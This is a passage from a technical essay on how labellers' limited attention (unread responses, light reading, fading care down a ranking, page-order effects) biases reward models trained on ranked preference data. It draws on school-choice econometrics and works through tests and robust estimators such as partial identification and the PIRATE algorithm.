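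An END token also can't correct for a labeller who stops because of the response that would come next, such as the one in the earlier example who stops at long responses. In the fitted model, END will account for some of those endings, and a low reward for the long response will account for the rest of the pattern. To separate the two, a developer needs evidence from outside the list, such as a direct comparison between the long response and the ones that labellers ranked second.

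## Checking the effect of limited attention

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators spent an average of 419 seconds, or about seven minutes, choosing between two long answers to a deliberately difficult query. At that pace, comparing nine such answers would take about half an hour. Labellers who spend less time may leave some responses unread, and the missing ranks of those responses are then no evidence of their quality. They may also read a response too lightly to notice what makes it better or worse, so that their ranking reflects a real but weak comparison.

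### Responses the labeller never read

Economists use the term "consideration set" for the options a person weighs. A labeller who is shown responses A, B and C but skips C has a consideration set of A and B, and will pick the better of those two even if C is better than both.

Suppose the responses have weights of 4 for A, 3 for C and 2 for B. Labellers always read A and B but read C only half the time. Each labeller names the best response they have read.

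| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices when the labeller reads all three | 44.4% | 22.2% | 33.3% |
| Choices when the labeller skips C | 66.7% | 33.3% | 0% |
| All choices together | 55.6% | 27.8% | 16.7% |
| True weight | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Weight the developer infers | 4 | 2 | 1.2 |

The standard fit assumes that labellers read every response, so it ranks B above C when C should be above B. Collecting more choices only makes the developer more confident in the wrong order. The fit also looks perfect, because some set of weights can always reproduce three shares from a single set of responses. The fit ranks C above B only if labellers read C more than 75% of the time.

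The error affects only C. A still beats B by 2 to 1, because skipping C doesn't change how labellers compare the other two.

The same problem occurs in New York City's high school admissions, where about 80,000 students a year choose from more than 700 programmes and may list up to 12. In *Distributional Impacts of Centralized School Choice*, Lee and Son (2022) found that students were significantly less likely to apply to schools on the later pages of the city's directory. They estimate that students would be about twice as likely to get one of their five favourite schools if they considered every school.

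Lee and Son also point out that overlooking a school affects whether a student lists it, but not the order of the schools listed. Similarly, if a labeller overlooks C and returns "A, then B", the order of A and B is still reliable. The cautious reading from earlier therefore still holds, but assuming weak truth-telling would wrongly place C last.

To separate students' preferences from their failure to notice some schools, Lee and Son assume that the directory page on which a school appears affects whether students consider it but not how much they like it. A response's position on the screen could serve the same purpose in labelling, and software can randomise it. The method would fail if position also influenced labellers who had read every response.

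### Learning what people considered from what they chose

*Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (Wang, 2026) reviews several ways to infer preferences when people overlook options. One, by Manzini and Mariotti, assumes that a person considers each option with a fixed probability, whatever the other options are. If response C is a labeller's favourite and they read it half the time, they will pick it half the time from every set that contains it. They will pick their second favourite more often when C is removed. An analyst can therefore compare choices across sets to recover the labeller's order of preference and the chance that they read each response.

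Masatlioglu and colleagues assume instead that removing an overlooked option doesn't change what the person considers. Suppose a labeller picks A from A, B and C, but picks C after the developer removes B. The labeller must then have considered B, so they must prefer A to B.

Both methods need the same responses to appear in different sets. Neither can be used if a labelling project shows each set only once, so a developer would have to plan for the overlap.

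Showing labellers two responses at a time is simpler. *Revealed Preference Analysis Under Limited Attention* (2022) notes that if people always consider at least two options, their choices from pairs fully reveal their preferences. In the example, labellers who read both responses would choose C over B 60% of the time, which restores the correct order. But labellers shown a pair may not read both responses. If they still skipped C half the time, and picked B whenever they did, B would win 70% of the time.

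Some experimental evidence supports treating attention and preference as separate. *Random Utility and Limited Consideration* (2018) analyses choices under risk in an experiment that varied how much effort it took to consider the options. The options people considered changed with the effort required, while the data were consistent with stable preferences.

### Responses read too lightly

Rational inattention is a theory of how much people choose to learn before they decide. Christopher Sims developed it, and Matějka and McKay applied it to choices between options. At first, a person doesn't know how good each option is. Learning more takes effort, and the effort grows with how much it reduces their uncertainty, so they learn only as much as the expected gain justifies. The theory therefore predicts that labellers paid by the task, who gain little from a better answer, will learn little.

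The theory can also explain why labellers leave some responses unread. If a response seems unlikely to be the best, checking it may not be worth any effort, and the labeller then never chooses it.

Wang estimates such a model for workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online platform for short paid tasks, who must decide whether to take a task before they know how hard they will find it. In the fitted model, workers take 2.6% of tasks at the estimated cost of information, 8.9% if that cost halves, and 12.9% if they know everything. These simulations cover whether people accept work, not how well they do it, but they suggest that small information costs can strongly affect what people on such platforms choose.

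Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, brings the idea to preference labels with a short formula:

log-odds of choosing y over z = default + attention × [r(y) − r(z)]

Here r is the reward a labeller would assign after taking in everything relevant, which corresponds to the true preference. Attention is a non-negative number that can differ from pair to pair. The default is a pull towards one response for reasons unrelated to its quality, such as its position or a familiar format. When the default is 0 and attention is 1, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model. Xing presents the formula as a simplification motivated by rational inattention, not as a general consequence of the theory.

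Suppose y is better than z by 2. With full attention (1), labellers choose y 88% of the time. With attention of 0.1, they choose it only 55% of the time, the same rate as with full attention and a gap of 0.2. Xing distinguishes pairs that are hard because the responses are close from pairs that are hard because the difference is hidden. Standard training treats the responses as close in both cases. Asking the same people again doesn't help tell the cases apart, because they will contradict themselves equally often in either. Hidden differences are more dangerous, since a fluent answer with a subtle but serious error may look about as good as a correct one.

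Low attention also makes labels much less useful. The information a label carries about the reward gap falls with the square of attention, so halving attention means a developer needs about four times as many labels. For a gap of 1, Xing's bound implies that identifying the better response with 95% reliability takes at least four labels at full attention and at least 325 at a tenth of that attention.

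### How correct majorities can give a wrong ranking

Low attention would do limited harm if it were the same for every pair, because it would shrink all the rewards by the same factor without changing their order. Xing shows that uneven attention can reverse the order, even when most labellers get every pair right.

His example has no defaults and three responses, with true rewards of 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. The table uses one of the scales for which he confirms the result.

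| Pair | True reward gap | Attention | Log-odds | Labellers who choose the better response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| B and C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 88% |

This could happen if B and C had the same layout and differed in one visible number, while A was organised differently and took effort to compare with either.

With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, Bradley–Terry training gives rewards of about 0.98 to A, 1.11 to B and 0 to C, so B ranks first. This happens because the comparisons with C also affect the estimated gap between A and B. B appears to be 2 better than C and A only 0.4 better, which suggests that B leads A by 1.6. In the direct comparison, A leads B by 0.4. Training has to compromise between the two, and the indirect evidence outweighs the direct evidence. The trained model predicts that A beats B 47% of the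 time, although 60% of labellers chose A over B.

No set of rewards can fit these labels exactly. Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds of A over B plus those of B over C must equal those of A over C, but here the first two sum to 2.4 and the third is 0.4. Xing proves that an exact fit exists if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every loop of comparisons.

Passing this check doesn't prove that the rewards are right. If labellers always favour bullet points by the same amount, the log-odds still cancel around every loop, and training adds the bonus for bullet points to the reward.

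### Why choices alone cannot separate reward from attention

A more flexible reward model would not solve the problem. Xing's proof is short. Take any rewards you like and any levels of attention, and set the default for each pair to

default = observed log-odds − attention × assumed reward gap

The formula then reproduces the observed choices exactly. Since this works for every set of rewards, the choices cannot rule any of them out. If 60% of labellers choose A over B, for instance, the log-odds are about 0.4, and all of these explanations fit:

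| Explanation | Reward of A minus reward of B | Attention | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is slightly better, and labellers read carefully | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| A is much better, but labellers barely notice | 4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| B is better, but A has the favoured position | −1 | 1 | 1.4 |

Without defaults, the better response wins the majority in every pair to which labellers pay any attention, so majorities reveal the order of the responses but not the size of the gaps between them. In the three-response example, the majorities give the correct order of A, then B, then C. A method that builds its ranking from the winner of each pair, like the one Migali and colleagues use, would therefore avoid the reversal. But it needs enough labellers on each pair to establish which response the majority prefers, and few preference datasets have that many.

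Otherwise the developer needs information beyond the labellers' choices. Wang proves that an analyst can separate tastes from the difficulty of acquiring information if one observed factor changes the payoffs and another changes only how hard it is to learn about them. A labelling project might do this by planting errors of known severity in some responses and randomly varying how hard the text is to read.

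### Evidence from arena votes and response times

Xing looked for signs of uneven attention in 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes on 64 language models. He dropped ties, which were 31% of the votes, and kept pairs of models with at least 100 decisive votes. This left 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. He then split the log-odds into a part that a set of scores could explain and a cyclic remainder.

The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the total, measured in squared log-odds. Chance alone produces some cycles, so Xing simulated 2,000 sets of votes from the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model. The average cyclic share in the simulations was 2.5%, and fewer than 1% reached 4.2% (p = 0.008). A single score per model therefore doesn't fully describe these votes.

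The departure is small. In the three-response example, the cyclic share is 31%. The p-value also rises to 0.06 when ties count as half a win for each side, and the effect is no longer significant if pairs with fewer votes are included as well.

Xing adds that limited attention isn't the only possible cause of the cycles. The votes combine many prompts and many people, and that mixture can produce cycles even if everyone reads carefully. For example, one model may win on the coding questions people ask of one pair and lose on the essay questions they ask of another. The platform also chose which pairs to show. The test scores whole models, so it doesn't measure how often a reward model would misjudge a single response.

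His second test concerns response times. It uses an earlier experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. The task tested perception rather than preferences, but the experimenters knew the true gap in every trial.

The most sensitive participant responded six times as strongly to the same gap as the least sensitive. A choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question, but only 0.0001 bits about how much closer. Response time carried 0.035 bits about the size of the gap, because people took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest.

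Labellers may behave similarly. de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, tracked how 300 people read pairs of responses. Those who disagreed about a pair had read more slowly (338 milliseconds per word) than those who agreed (315). This fits the idea that harder pairs take longer, but the difference is slight. Timing is also harder to interpret for text than for bars, which people can take in at a glance, because a fast choice between two essays may mean either that one was obviously better or that the labeller read neither.

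### Noise in the lower ranks

Attention may also fade as a labeller works down a ranking. Economists have seen signs of this in surveys. Yan and Yoo (2014), in *The seeming unreliability of rank-ordered data as a consequence of model misspecification*, trace the finding to Chapman and Staelin, who reported in 1982 that Plackett–Luce estimates change with how many places in the ranking an analyst uses. Hausman and Ruud observed in 1987 that the estimates often shrink towards zero with each lower place, as if people were less certain about the options they liked less.

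For example, suppose labellers have ranked the best responses and have two left, with weights of 2 and 1. If all of them order these two with normal care, the better one comes first 67% of the time. If half have stopped trying and order them at random, that figure falls to 58%, and the estimated odds fall from 2:1 to 1.4:1.

Fok, Paap and van Dijk (2012), in *A rank-ordered logit model with unobserved heterogeneity in ranking capabilities*, warn that using complete rankings can cause substantial bias when some people are unable to do the task. Keeping only first choices discards the careful answers people gave further down. Their model, first set out in van Dijk, Fok and Paap (2007), *A rank-ordered logit model with unobserved heterogeneity in ranking*, divides people into hidden groups by how far down they can rank, and estimates these groups together with the preferences. In their simulations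 and an application, it gave more precise estimates than first choices alone and avoided the bias from complete rankings.

Yan and Yoo show that the wrong assumption about noise can also make estimates shrink, so shrinkage doesn't prove that people ranked carelessly. They take three options with true rewards of 2.22, 1.11 and 0, and give everyone normally distributed noise with the same variance as the Gumbel noise that the standard model assumes. Each person ranks the options in exactly the order they perceive, so nobody's attention fades. The standard model gives the two better options rewards of 2.33 and 1.30 when fitted to first choices, but 1.97 and 0.95 when fitted to complete rankings.

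A developer who sees this pattern could check whether it is stronger for long responses or late in a working session. Fatigue would make it stronger in those cases, but a wrong noise distribution alone would not. Whichever the cause, the lower places deserve less weight than the standard formula gives them. This includes the comparison between the last ranked response and the unranked ones, which weak truth-telling depends on.

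### The order of responses on the page

Order effects in people seem to be small, at least when they compare two responses. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), annotators favoured the second response over the first by a margin of 5.1%. The researchers suggest that the later response may have made a stronger impression, or that stronger models may have happened to write more of the second responses. de Langis and colleagues randomised the positions, which removes the second explanation, and found no significant bias either way. They had nearly 3,000 judgments, so they would probably have detected a bias as large as the one in *HelpSteer2-Preference*.

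AI judges are more sensitive to position. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) showed twelve AI judges pairs of responses in both orders. The judges picked whichever response came first in 15.0% of comparisons and whichever came second in 4.2%. The effect was strongest when they judged relevance and weakest when they judged naturalness.

*When the Judge Acts* (2026) tested whether Qwen, a model choosing between images, favoured the first image because it was asked for a full ranking, where the first label is the natural one to write down first. When asked only for a choice, Qwen still picked the first image 44.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% expected by chance. It did so 51.8% of the time when arbitrary codes replaced the letters A to D.

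In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people compare four models side by side, and had GPT-4o play each of those people in the same experiment. The simulated users showed stronger position biases than the real ones. A developer therefore shouldn't use simulated labellers to estimate how much order affects human labellers' choices.

Randomising the order of responses on the page corrects much of the distortion when labellers skip responses because of their position. In the earlier example with weights of 4, 3 and 2, labellers might read the last response only half the time, whichever one it is. If each response is equally likely to come last, A then wins 42.9% of choices, C wins 33.8% and B wins 23.3%. The ranking is right again, although the gaps are a little too small.

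Randomising the order of responses can't help if labellers skip a response because of a visible feature such as its length. People show little sign of avoiding long responses when comparing pairs, since they chose the longer one in 60.2% of the comparisons in *PRIMEAPE*. They may avoid long responses more when they have nine to get through.

### All at once or one pair at a time

Developers can also show responses in sequence. Das (2026), in *Pairwise Beats All-at-Once*, argues that people choose better this way, and gives the example of someone who values coffee at 8, juice at 7 and tea at 6. Shown all three together, they may overlook coffee and pick juice. If they compare coffee with tea, then the winner with juice, they choose coffee.

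Das's case is theoretical, with no data from participants, and it assumes that people compare two options accurately. If comparisons are noisy, their order can affect which option wins. In the running example, suppose a labeller compares A with B, then compares the winner with C. If they judge each pair afresh, C wins 49% of the time and A only 38%, because C has to win only one comparison. The developer can avoid this error by training on the separate comparisons and ignoring which option won overall.

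That remedy fails if the labeller's impressions carry over from one comparison to the next. The first winner will then tend to be a response the labeller judged too favourably, so it will beat C too often. The overall winner is then the reliable result, and the developer should treat it as a choice from all three. Experiments comparing the two formats with labellers would help settle which case is more common, but there seem to be none so far.

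### How labellers actually read

Direct measurements of people reading language models' responses are few, and the most detailed ones cover only one or two responses at a time.

de Langis and colleagues blurred the text of 1,000 pairs and had participants reveal it by moving the mouse. Three people judged each pair. They rarely skipped words near the start of a response but often skipped those near the end, and they skipped more words in the response they rejected (21.7 on average) than in the one they chose (15.6). The researchers think that people often recognise the worse response early and stop reading it. The reverse is also possible, since a labeller might reject a response because they never reached its best part.

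Participants who agreed about a pair had read 58% of the words, and those who disagreed had read 57%. The researchers take this as a sign that skimming doesn't necessarily harm the labels. But participants can agree and still be wrong. For example, if everyone stops before the last paragraph, they will all miss a mistake in it.

Labellers in this study probably rarely ignored a response altogether. They read less than a tenth of the words in only 1.9% of trials, which the researchers excluded. However, each person judged just ten pairs, in an unusual interface that may have changed how they read.

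In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) tracked the eyes of 24 participants in a laboratory as they read two responses, one after the other. The participants, who all had at least a master's degree, never rested their eyes on about half the words. Readers routinely skip short and predictable words, so the participants didn't necessarily miss half the content.

Participants spent more time per word on rejected responses than on preferred ones. This and the finding that people skip more of the response they reject can both be true, because a reader could slow down over a flawed passage and then give up. The two studies also define rejection differently, because Lopez-Cardona and colleagues used the preferences in the original OpenAssistant data, not the participants' own.

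Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded 59 Mechanical Turk workers through their webcams, a setup closer to ordinary labelling conditions. The workers paid most attention to the early part of a response, especially when it was long, and read the response on the left faster than the one on the right. Some read steadily to the end, some turned back partway, and some barely read the response at all. The researchers had already removed 24 other workers after checking their summaries and how much of the text they had viewed, so the final data probably understate how common careless reading is.

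In the same study, a model that used mouse and eye movements predicted which response people preferred with 64% accuracy, compared with 55% for one that used only the text. People tend to spend longer on a response they like, so an analyst who treats a short reading time purely as a lack of attention and corrects for it may remove part of a real preference.

The four-way comparisons in *PRISM-X* are closer to a ranking task. After reading one response from each model, participants talked to all four for at least two minutes. They chose which model to talk to first and how many messages to send to each, and then ranked them. So they could give the models very different amounts of attention, although the instructions asked them to talk to each one enough to form an opinion. The number of messages measures how much someone used a model, but not whether they read its replies.

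None of these studies measures how often labellers leave a response unread when they have four to nine to rank. That rate determines whether C comes out above or below B in the example. Even a rough estimate would narrow C's true weight to a range.

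## Testing the assumption and estimating without it

A developer with no record of what labellers read can still check the lists themselves for problems. Under weak truth-telling and the Plackett–Luce model, the same rewards should fit every part of the data, including first and later choices, and small and large sets. If two parts lead to clearly different rewards, either the assumption or the model is wrong. Both may still be wrong when the rewards agree, because some errors affect every part equally.

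### First choices and later choices

The easiest test uses lists the developer already has. The developer fits one set of rewards to first choices and another to later choices, then compares the two.

In the earlier example, responses A, C and B have weights of 4, 3 and 2, but labellers read C only half the time. The developer infers weights of 4 for A, 2 for B and 1.2 for C from first choices. Suppose that labellers name their top two. Under the inferred weights, C should come second in 37.5% of the lists that begin with A (1.2/3.2). It comes second in only 24%, because labellers who skipped C are more likely to put A first and can't put C second.

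The pattern of the mismatch can help identify its cause. In the later choices, A's weight is still about 1.8 times B's, but B's weight is about 3 times C's, up from 1.7 times in the first choices. This suggests that the problem lies with C. If all the gaps shrank by a similar factor in the later choices, careless ranking lower down or a wrong assumption about noise would be more likely explanations. Yan and Yoo showed that normally distributed noise makes the two fits disagree even when everyone ranks carefully.

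The test misses any bias that is the same at every rank. Suppose every labeller reads C but marks it down by 0.92 for its length, whichever place they are filling. C's weight is then 1.2 at every rank, instead of the 3 it would be if labellers judged it as instructed, and the test still passes. The test also can't be used on forms that ask for a single choice.

### Small sets and large sets

A developer can also check whether the rewards change with the set of responses shown to labellers. This requires some responses to appear in more than one set, or at least a reward model that generalises across sets. For example, if a project randomly assigns prompts to sets of four or nine responses, the developer can train one reward model on each group and compare the models' scores for the same new responses.

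In the example, the weights inferred from all three responses predict that C will win 37.5% of its comparisons with B. If labellers read both responses when they see only two, C will win 60%, and the test will easily detect the difference. If they still skip C half the time, C will win 30%, which the test can also detect.

The number of comparisons needed depends on which rival C is tested against. Against A, the inferred weights predict that C will win 23.1% of comparisons. If labellers still skip C half the time, it will win 21.4%. Reliably detecting a difference this small would take about 5,000 comparisons, even if the prediction were exact.

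A failed test doesn't prove that labellers left something unread. Near-copies of a response can also change the estimated rewards between sets, because they violate independence of irrelevant alternatives. A constant penalty for length would pass both this test and the previous one.

### An estimator that does not need the assumption

The most formal test, a version of the Hausman test used by Fack and colleagues, compares an estimator that relies on weak truth-telling with one that doesn't. If weak truth-telling holds, both estimators approach the true values as data accumulate, and the first is more precise because it uses more information. If the assumption fails, only the second approaches the true values. A large gap between the estimates is therefore evidence against the assumption.

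For a single reward, the test statistic is

z = (second estimate − first estimate) / √(variance of second − variance of first)

The test subtracts the variances because the first estimator is the most precise possible when the assumption holds. A value above about 2 or below about −2 is unlikely to be due to chance. A joint test of many rewards combines the differences into one statistic.

Their second estimator uses students' final school assignments. It assumes stability, meaning that each student ends up at their favourite among the schools that would have taken them. Che and colleagues give an example with four schools, a, b, c and d, whose lowest accepted scores are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. A student with a score of 0.7 could have entered a, b or c. If this student is at b, stability implies that they prefer b to a and c, whatever they wrote on their list, but it implies nothing about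 how they rank d.

Fack and colleagues applied the test to 1,590 students choosing among 11 high schools in southern Paris, and rejected weak truth-telling (p < 0.01). The clearest case is School 8, a small school that 61% of students left off their lists. Fack and colleagues measured each school's appeal by how much further a typical student would travel to attend it instead of School 1. For School 8, the estimate was 1.6 km assuming weak truth-telling and 4.5 km assuming stability. The first estimate puts the school well below Schools 4, 5 and 6, while the second puts it slightly above all three. With the published confidence intervals, the formula above gives a z of about 6.4 for this school alone.

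The stability estimates also predicted 38% of students' actual assignments, compared with 22% for weak truth-telling. That comparison favours stability, because the researchers fitted its estimates to those same assignments. The order of students' top two choices is a fairer check, since only the weak truth-telling estimates used it. The stability estimates still did better, giving the observed order an average probability of 62%, compared with 55%.

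A simple graph supports the result. Almost every student who scored above the cutoff for each of the four most selective schools listed that school, and below the cutoff, the share who listed it fell quickly as scores fell. This kink remained after accounting for distance and for exam results that don't affect admission. A developer could draw a similar graph showing how often labellers rank the responses at each position on the page. If the software assigns positions at random, any slope is evidence that labellers omit responses for reasons other than quality.

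Passing the Hausman test gives little reassurance that estimates assuming weak truth-telling are accurate. Fack and colleagues ran simulations with 500 students and six schools. When students could list only four schools, 39% of students satisfied weak truth-telling, and the test rejected the assumption in every sample. When students could list all six, with a tiny penalty for each school listed, 79% satisfied it, and the test rejected it in only 37% of samples. But the estimates in the second case were still poor. For one school, the 95% confidence interval under weak truth-telling contained the true value only 23% of the time.

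The researchers stress that the result also depends on the rest of the model. If the model assumes the wrong distribution for the noise, the two estimators may disagree even when students listed their favourites truthfully.

In labelling, a suitable second estimator needs separate data, such as pairs that labellers demonstrably read in full. The stated comparisons are unsuitable because those from short top-k lists understate the gaps between responses. The two estimators would therefore disagree, and the test would reject weak truth-telling even if it held.

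### Why labelling has no equivalent of stability

Stability-based estimation requires each student's final school, each school's ranking of the students, and each school's cutoff. Labelling produces no equivalent data. Labellers don't end up with one of the responses as students end up with a school, and the finished model's behaviour depends on everyone's labels together, so it reveals little about any one person's preferences.

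The closest equivalent to the schools that would have taken a student is the set of responses a labeller read. Schools' cutoffs are usually known after admissions, but developers rarely know what a labeller read. Even a perfect reading log would not be enough, since the method requires that a person's options be unrelated to their unexplained tastes, and labellers may stop reading a response because they dislike it.

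Developers would also lose the method's protection against careless answers. Che and colleagues describe Hungarian data in which 17% of college applicants ranked a programme without a scholarship above the same programme with one. Only 4% of those applicants would have received a different place if they had corrected the mistake. Most such mistakes don't affect stability-based estimates, which use the outcome rather than the list. In labelling, the ranking is the only evidence, so harmless and harmful mistakes both enter the training data.

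Stability has limits in school choice too, because it doesn't reveal what students think of schools they couldn't get into (Li and Mourifié, 2025, *Robust Counterfactuals in Centralized Schools Choice Systems*). Researchers usually infer these preferences from similar students with higher scores, which can mislead if tastes vary with ability.

### Trusting only the order within each list

A developer who rejects weak truth-telling can still trust the order of the responses that a labeller ranked. If "b, then a" shows only that b is better than a, then a list that omits either response says nothing about which of the two is better. Those labellers might all prefer b, or all prefer a. For any two responses, this gives a pair of inequalities that Fack and colleagues use for schools:

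share of lists with b above a ≤ share of labellers who prefer b to a ≤ 1 − share of lists with a above b

In one example, labellers give top-2 lists from four responses with weights of 4 for b, 3 for a, 2 for c and 1 for d. They rank b above a in 20% of lists and a above b in 17.1%, so the share who prefer b to a is between 20% and 82.9%. The true figure is 57.1%, but the inequalities alone can't show that most labellers prefer b. The reward for b could be anywhere from 1.39 lower than the reward for a to 1.58 higher.

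This is partial identification, where the data and assumptions narrow an unknown to a range but not to a single value. More lists would make the estimates of the range's ends more precise but would not close the gap between them. The range is valid whatever the reason for the omissions. It also avoids the distortion that comes from discarding unranked responses, because lists that omit a or b still count, as cases where the labeller's preference between them is unknown.

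The width of the range equals the share of lists that omit at least one of the two responses, so short lists give wide ranges. The table shows this for nine equally good responses, where the true figure for any pair is 50%.

| Responses ranked, out of nine | Lists that rank both responses in a given pair | Range for the share who prefer the first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% to 100% |
| 2 | 2.8% | 1.4% to 98.6% |
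| 3 | 8.3% | 4.2% to 95.8% |
| 6 | 41.7% | 20.8% to 79.2% |
| 8 | 77.8% | 38.9% to 61.1% |

A single best choice therefore reveals nothing at all under this cautious reading, since it contains no order.

Ranges can be narrower when the same few numbers apply to many pairs. For instance, if a reward model gives a fixed penalty for a factual error, that penalty must satisfy the inequalities for every pair in which one response contains an error, so only values within all of those ranges remain possible. Even so, the gain may be small. Students in the Paris data ranked an average of 6.6 out of 11 schools, yet Fack and colleagues found the inequalities too weak to be informative on their own. They attribute this partly to the wide ranges and partly to conservative statistical methods.

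Combining several sources of evidence about the same person helps more. Li and Mourifié represent what they know about each student as a partial order, add the comparisons that follow from other evidence, and then add any further comparisons that these together imply. If a labeller ranks b above a, 12 of the 24 possible orders of four responses remain. If the same labeller separately says that a is better than c, then b must also be better than c, and only four orders remain.

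They also study what a list reveals when the researcher knows only some of the schools a student considered. A developer could treat reading logs similarly. If the log shows that a labeller read c before returning "b, then a", but doesn't show whether they read d, the developer could rank c below a and leave d's place open. This also reduces the 12 orders to four, although it assumes that the labeller picked the best of the responses they had read.

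A range can be enough to make a decision. Li and Mourifié calculate bounds on how two policies would change admissions to science and engineering programmes in Chile. One gives more weight to school grades and less to exams, and the other compares exam scores within each gender. Without settling on one set of preferences, they find that both policies could reduce the gender gap, especially among students with high scores. A developer could likewise check whether the same response is best for every set of rewards within the bounds.

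### How good could the unread response be?

Partial knowledge of how often labellers read a response can give a much narrower range. In the best-of-three example, A wins 55.6% of choices, B 27.8% and C 16.7%. Suppose the developer is confident that everyone read A and B, but knows only that labellers read C at least half the time.

Set B's weight to 1. A's weight is then 2, however often labellers read C. If labellers read C with probability q and its weight is c, they choose it with probability

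q × c / (3 + c)

Setting this equal to C's share of choices, s, and solving for c gives

c = 3s / (q − s)

| How often labellers read C | C's weight relative to B |
|---|---|
| Always | 0.6 |
| 80% | 0.79 |
| 66.7% | 1.0 |
| 50% | 1.5 |

C's weight therefore lies between 0.6 and 1.5 times B's, so we can't tell from the data which is better. C is worse than B if labellers read it more than two thirds of the time, and better if they read it less. Under weak truth-telling, we would use the first row and conclude that C is clearly worse.

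The same calculation shows that A is the best of the three. C would match A's weight of 2 only if labellers read C just 42% of the time, which the developer has ruled out. A developer who only needs the best response can stop here, but one who wants to train on "B over C" should leave that comparison out of the training data.

With 1,000 choices, sampling error in C's share widens the range to roughly 0.5 to 1.8. With a million choices, the range would be very close to 0.6 to 1.5, and the developer would have to learn more about reading to narrow it further.

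The calculation assumes that labellers who skipped C would have liked it as much as those who read it. If some labellers could tell at a glance that they would not choose C, its weight could be 0.6 even though only half of the labellers read it. If instead everyone who skipped C would have chosen it, it would have won 66.7% of choices and beaten A. Without this assumption, we cannot tell from the data which response is best.

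### Recovering the order with PIRATE

PIRATE, an algorithm by Migali and colleagues, assumes that each person has a full ranking in mind and reveals only some comparisons from it. Which comparisons a person reveals may depend on positions in the ranking, such as first and second, but not on which items hold them. Under this condition, which the researchers call positional censoring, the algorithm needs neither the Plackett–Luce model nor a known reason for the missing comparisons.

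A best-of-set choice, for example, reveals that the first-place item beats all the others. A top-k list reveals the order of the first k items and that each of them beats all the rest. The pattern can vary between people, as long as it is unrelated to their rankings. Weak truth-telling is a special case in which everyone reveals a top-k list and k is unrelated to preferences. PIRATE can be used without knowing which pattern produced each list.

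The algorithm works in four steps:

1. For each pair of items, count how often each beats the other in the revealed comparisons.
2. If one item wins by a large enough margin, draw an arrow from it to the other. The result is called a dominance graph.
3. Follow the arrows. If b leads to a and a leads to c, place b above c, even if few people compared b with c.
4. When the arrows fix the order of as many top items as the user wants, return that order. Otherwise, ask for more data.

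The margin in the second step depends on the amount of data. With n items, T lists and N comparisons of a pair, an item must win more than half of them by at least

√(ln(3Tn/δ) / N)

where δ is the acceptable chance of a wrong answer.

PIRATE relies on direct comparisons because results against a shared opponent can put items in the wrong order. Migali and colleagues give an example with three items in which people reveal only their top two. The second-best item beats the best in 30% of their comparisons, while the worst item beats the best in 40% of theirs, so scoring items by their results against the best one would rank the worst item second. When people compare the lower two directly, the second-best item wins 70% of the time. This kind of error helps explain why only PIRATE recovered the true order in the simulation where people ordered just their top three and bottom three of 15 items.

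The researchers prove that PIRATE eventually stops and that its answer is correct with probability above 1 − δ. Apart from logarithmic terms, no method with the same guarantee can need fewer lists in the worst case. The proof requires two assumptions about how people rank:

- There is a consensus order, and swapping two items to agree with it always makes a ranking more likely, wherever the other items are.
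- Every possible ranking occurs at least occasionally.

The second assumption requires some noise. If everyone always ranks b first and reveals only that, no amount of data can show which of the other items is second. Both the Plackett–Luce and the standard Mallows models meet these conditions if no two items are equally good.

Divided opinion can break the first assumption. Suppose 55% of labellers rank three responses a, b, c and the other 45% rank them c, b, a, with very little noise. Everyone reveals only the order of their top two. Most labellers prefer b to c, but almost all who reveal a comparison between the two prefer c. PIRATE would therefore put c above b. A developer shouldn't use PIRATE to merge rankings of political answers without first checking whether labellers are divided in this way.

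The condition on omissions is a greater difficulty for labelling, because labellers often skip a response for reasons unrelated to its rank. Suppose response C is long, and labellers rank it only when it is their favourite. C then wins every stated comparison in which it appears, so PIRATE will rank it above A even if A is better. In the best-of-three example, where half the labellers never read C, C is ranked too low instead. If the developer counts each choice as a win over the other two responses, B beats C in 62.5% of the comparisons between them. More data would only make PIRATE more likely to return the wrong order.

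Positional censoring also doesn't cover a response that labellers skip because of its place on the page, if it always appears there. Shuffling the responses can fix this. If labellers skip whichever response comes last, and every response is equally likely to come last, the skipped response is equally likely to hold any rank. The developer must then use only the stated comparisons, since the labeller never compared the unread response with the others.

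Using only the stated comparisons takes far more data. Suppose labellers give top-2 lists from four responses with weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the acceptable error is 5%. If the developer treats unranked responses as worse, the average counts reach PIRATE's margin for the full order after about 2,800 lists. Reaching the same margin with stated comparisons alone takes about 450,000 lists, because the two weakest responses appear together in fewer than 5% of lists and the better one wins only 53% of those comparisons.

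On real data, PIRATE's advantage has been small. Migali and colleagues tested it on people's sushi rankings, keeping only the top three and bottom three places. PIRATE did slightly better than three standard methods, but they say there were too few rankings to show a clear difference. On film ratings, it learned about as fast as the other methods.

PIRATE also returns an order rather than rewards, and it can't score a response that nobody has ranked. It is therefore better suited to checking a reward model than to training one. A developer could collect many rankings of a few sets of responses and check whether the reward model puts the responses in each set in the same order as PIRATE does.

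### Modelling which responses labellers considered

A developer can estimate reading and rewards together instead of settling for a range or an order. A consideration-set model assigns a probability to each set of responses that a labeller might have read, then applies the usual choice formula within that set. As the table of reading rates shows, a good response that few people read can win as often as a poor one that everyone reads. Choices from a single set of offered responses therefore can't separate reading from rewards, and the developer needs something else to vary.

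One option is to vary which responses appear together and rely on Manzini and Mariotti's assumption of a fixed reading rate. In the example, C wins 16.7% of choices from all three responses and 30% of choices against B alone, which gives two equations:

q × c / (3 + c) = 0.167

q × c / (1 + c) = 0.30

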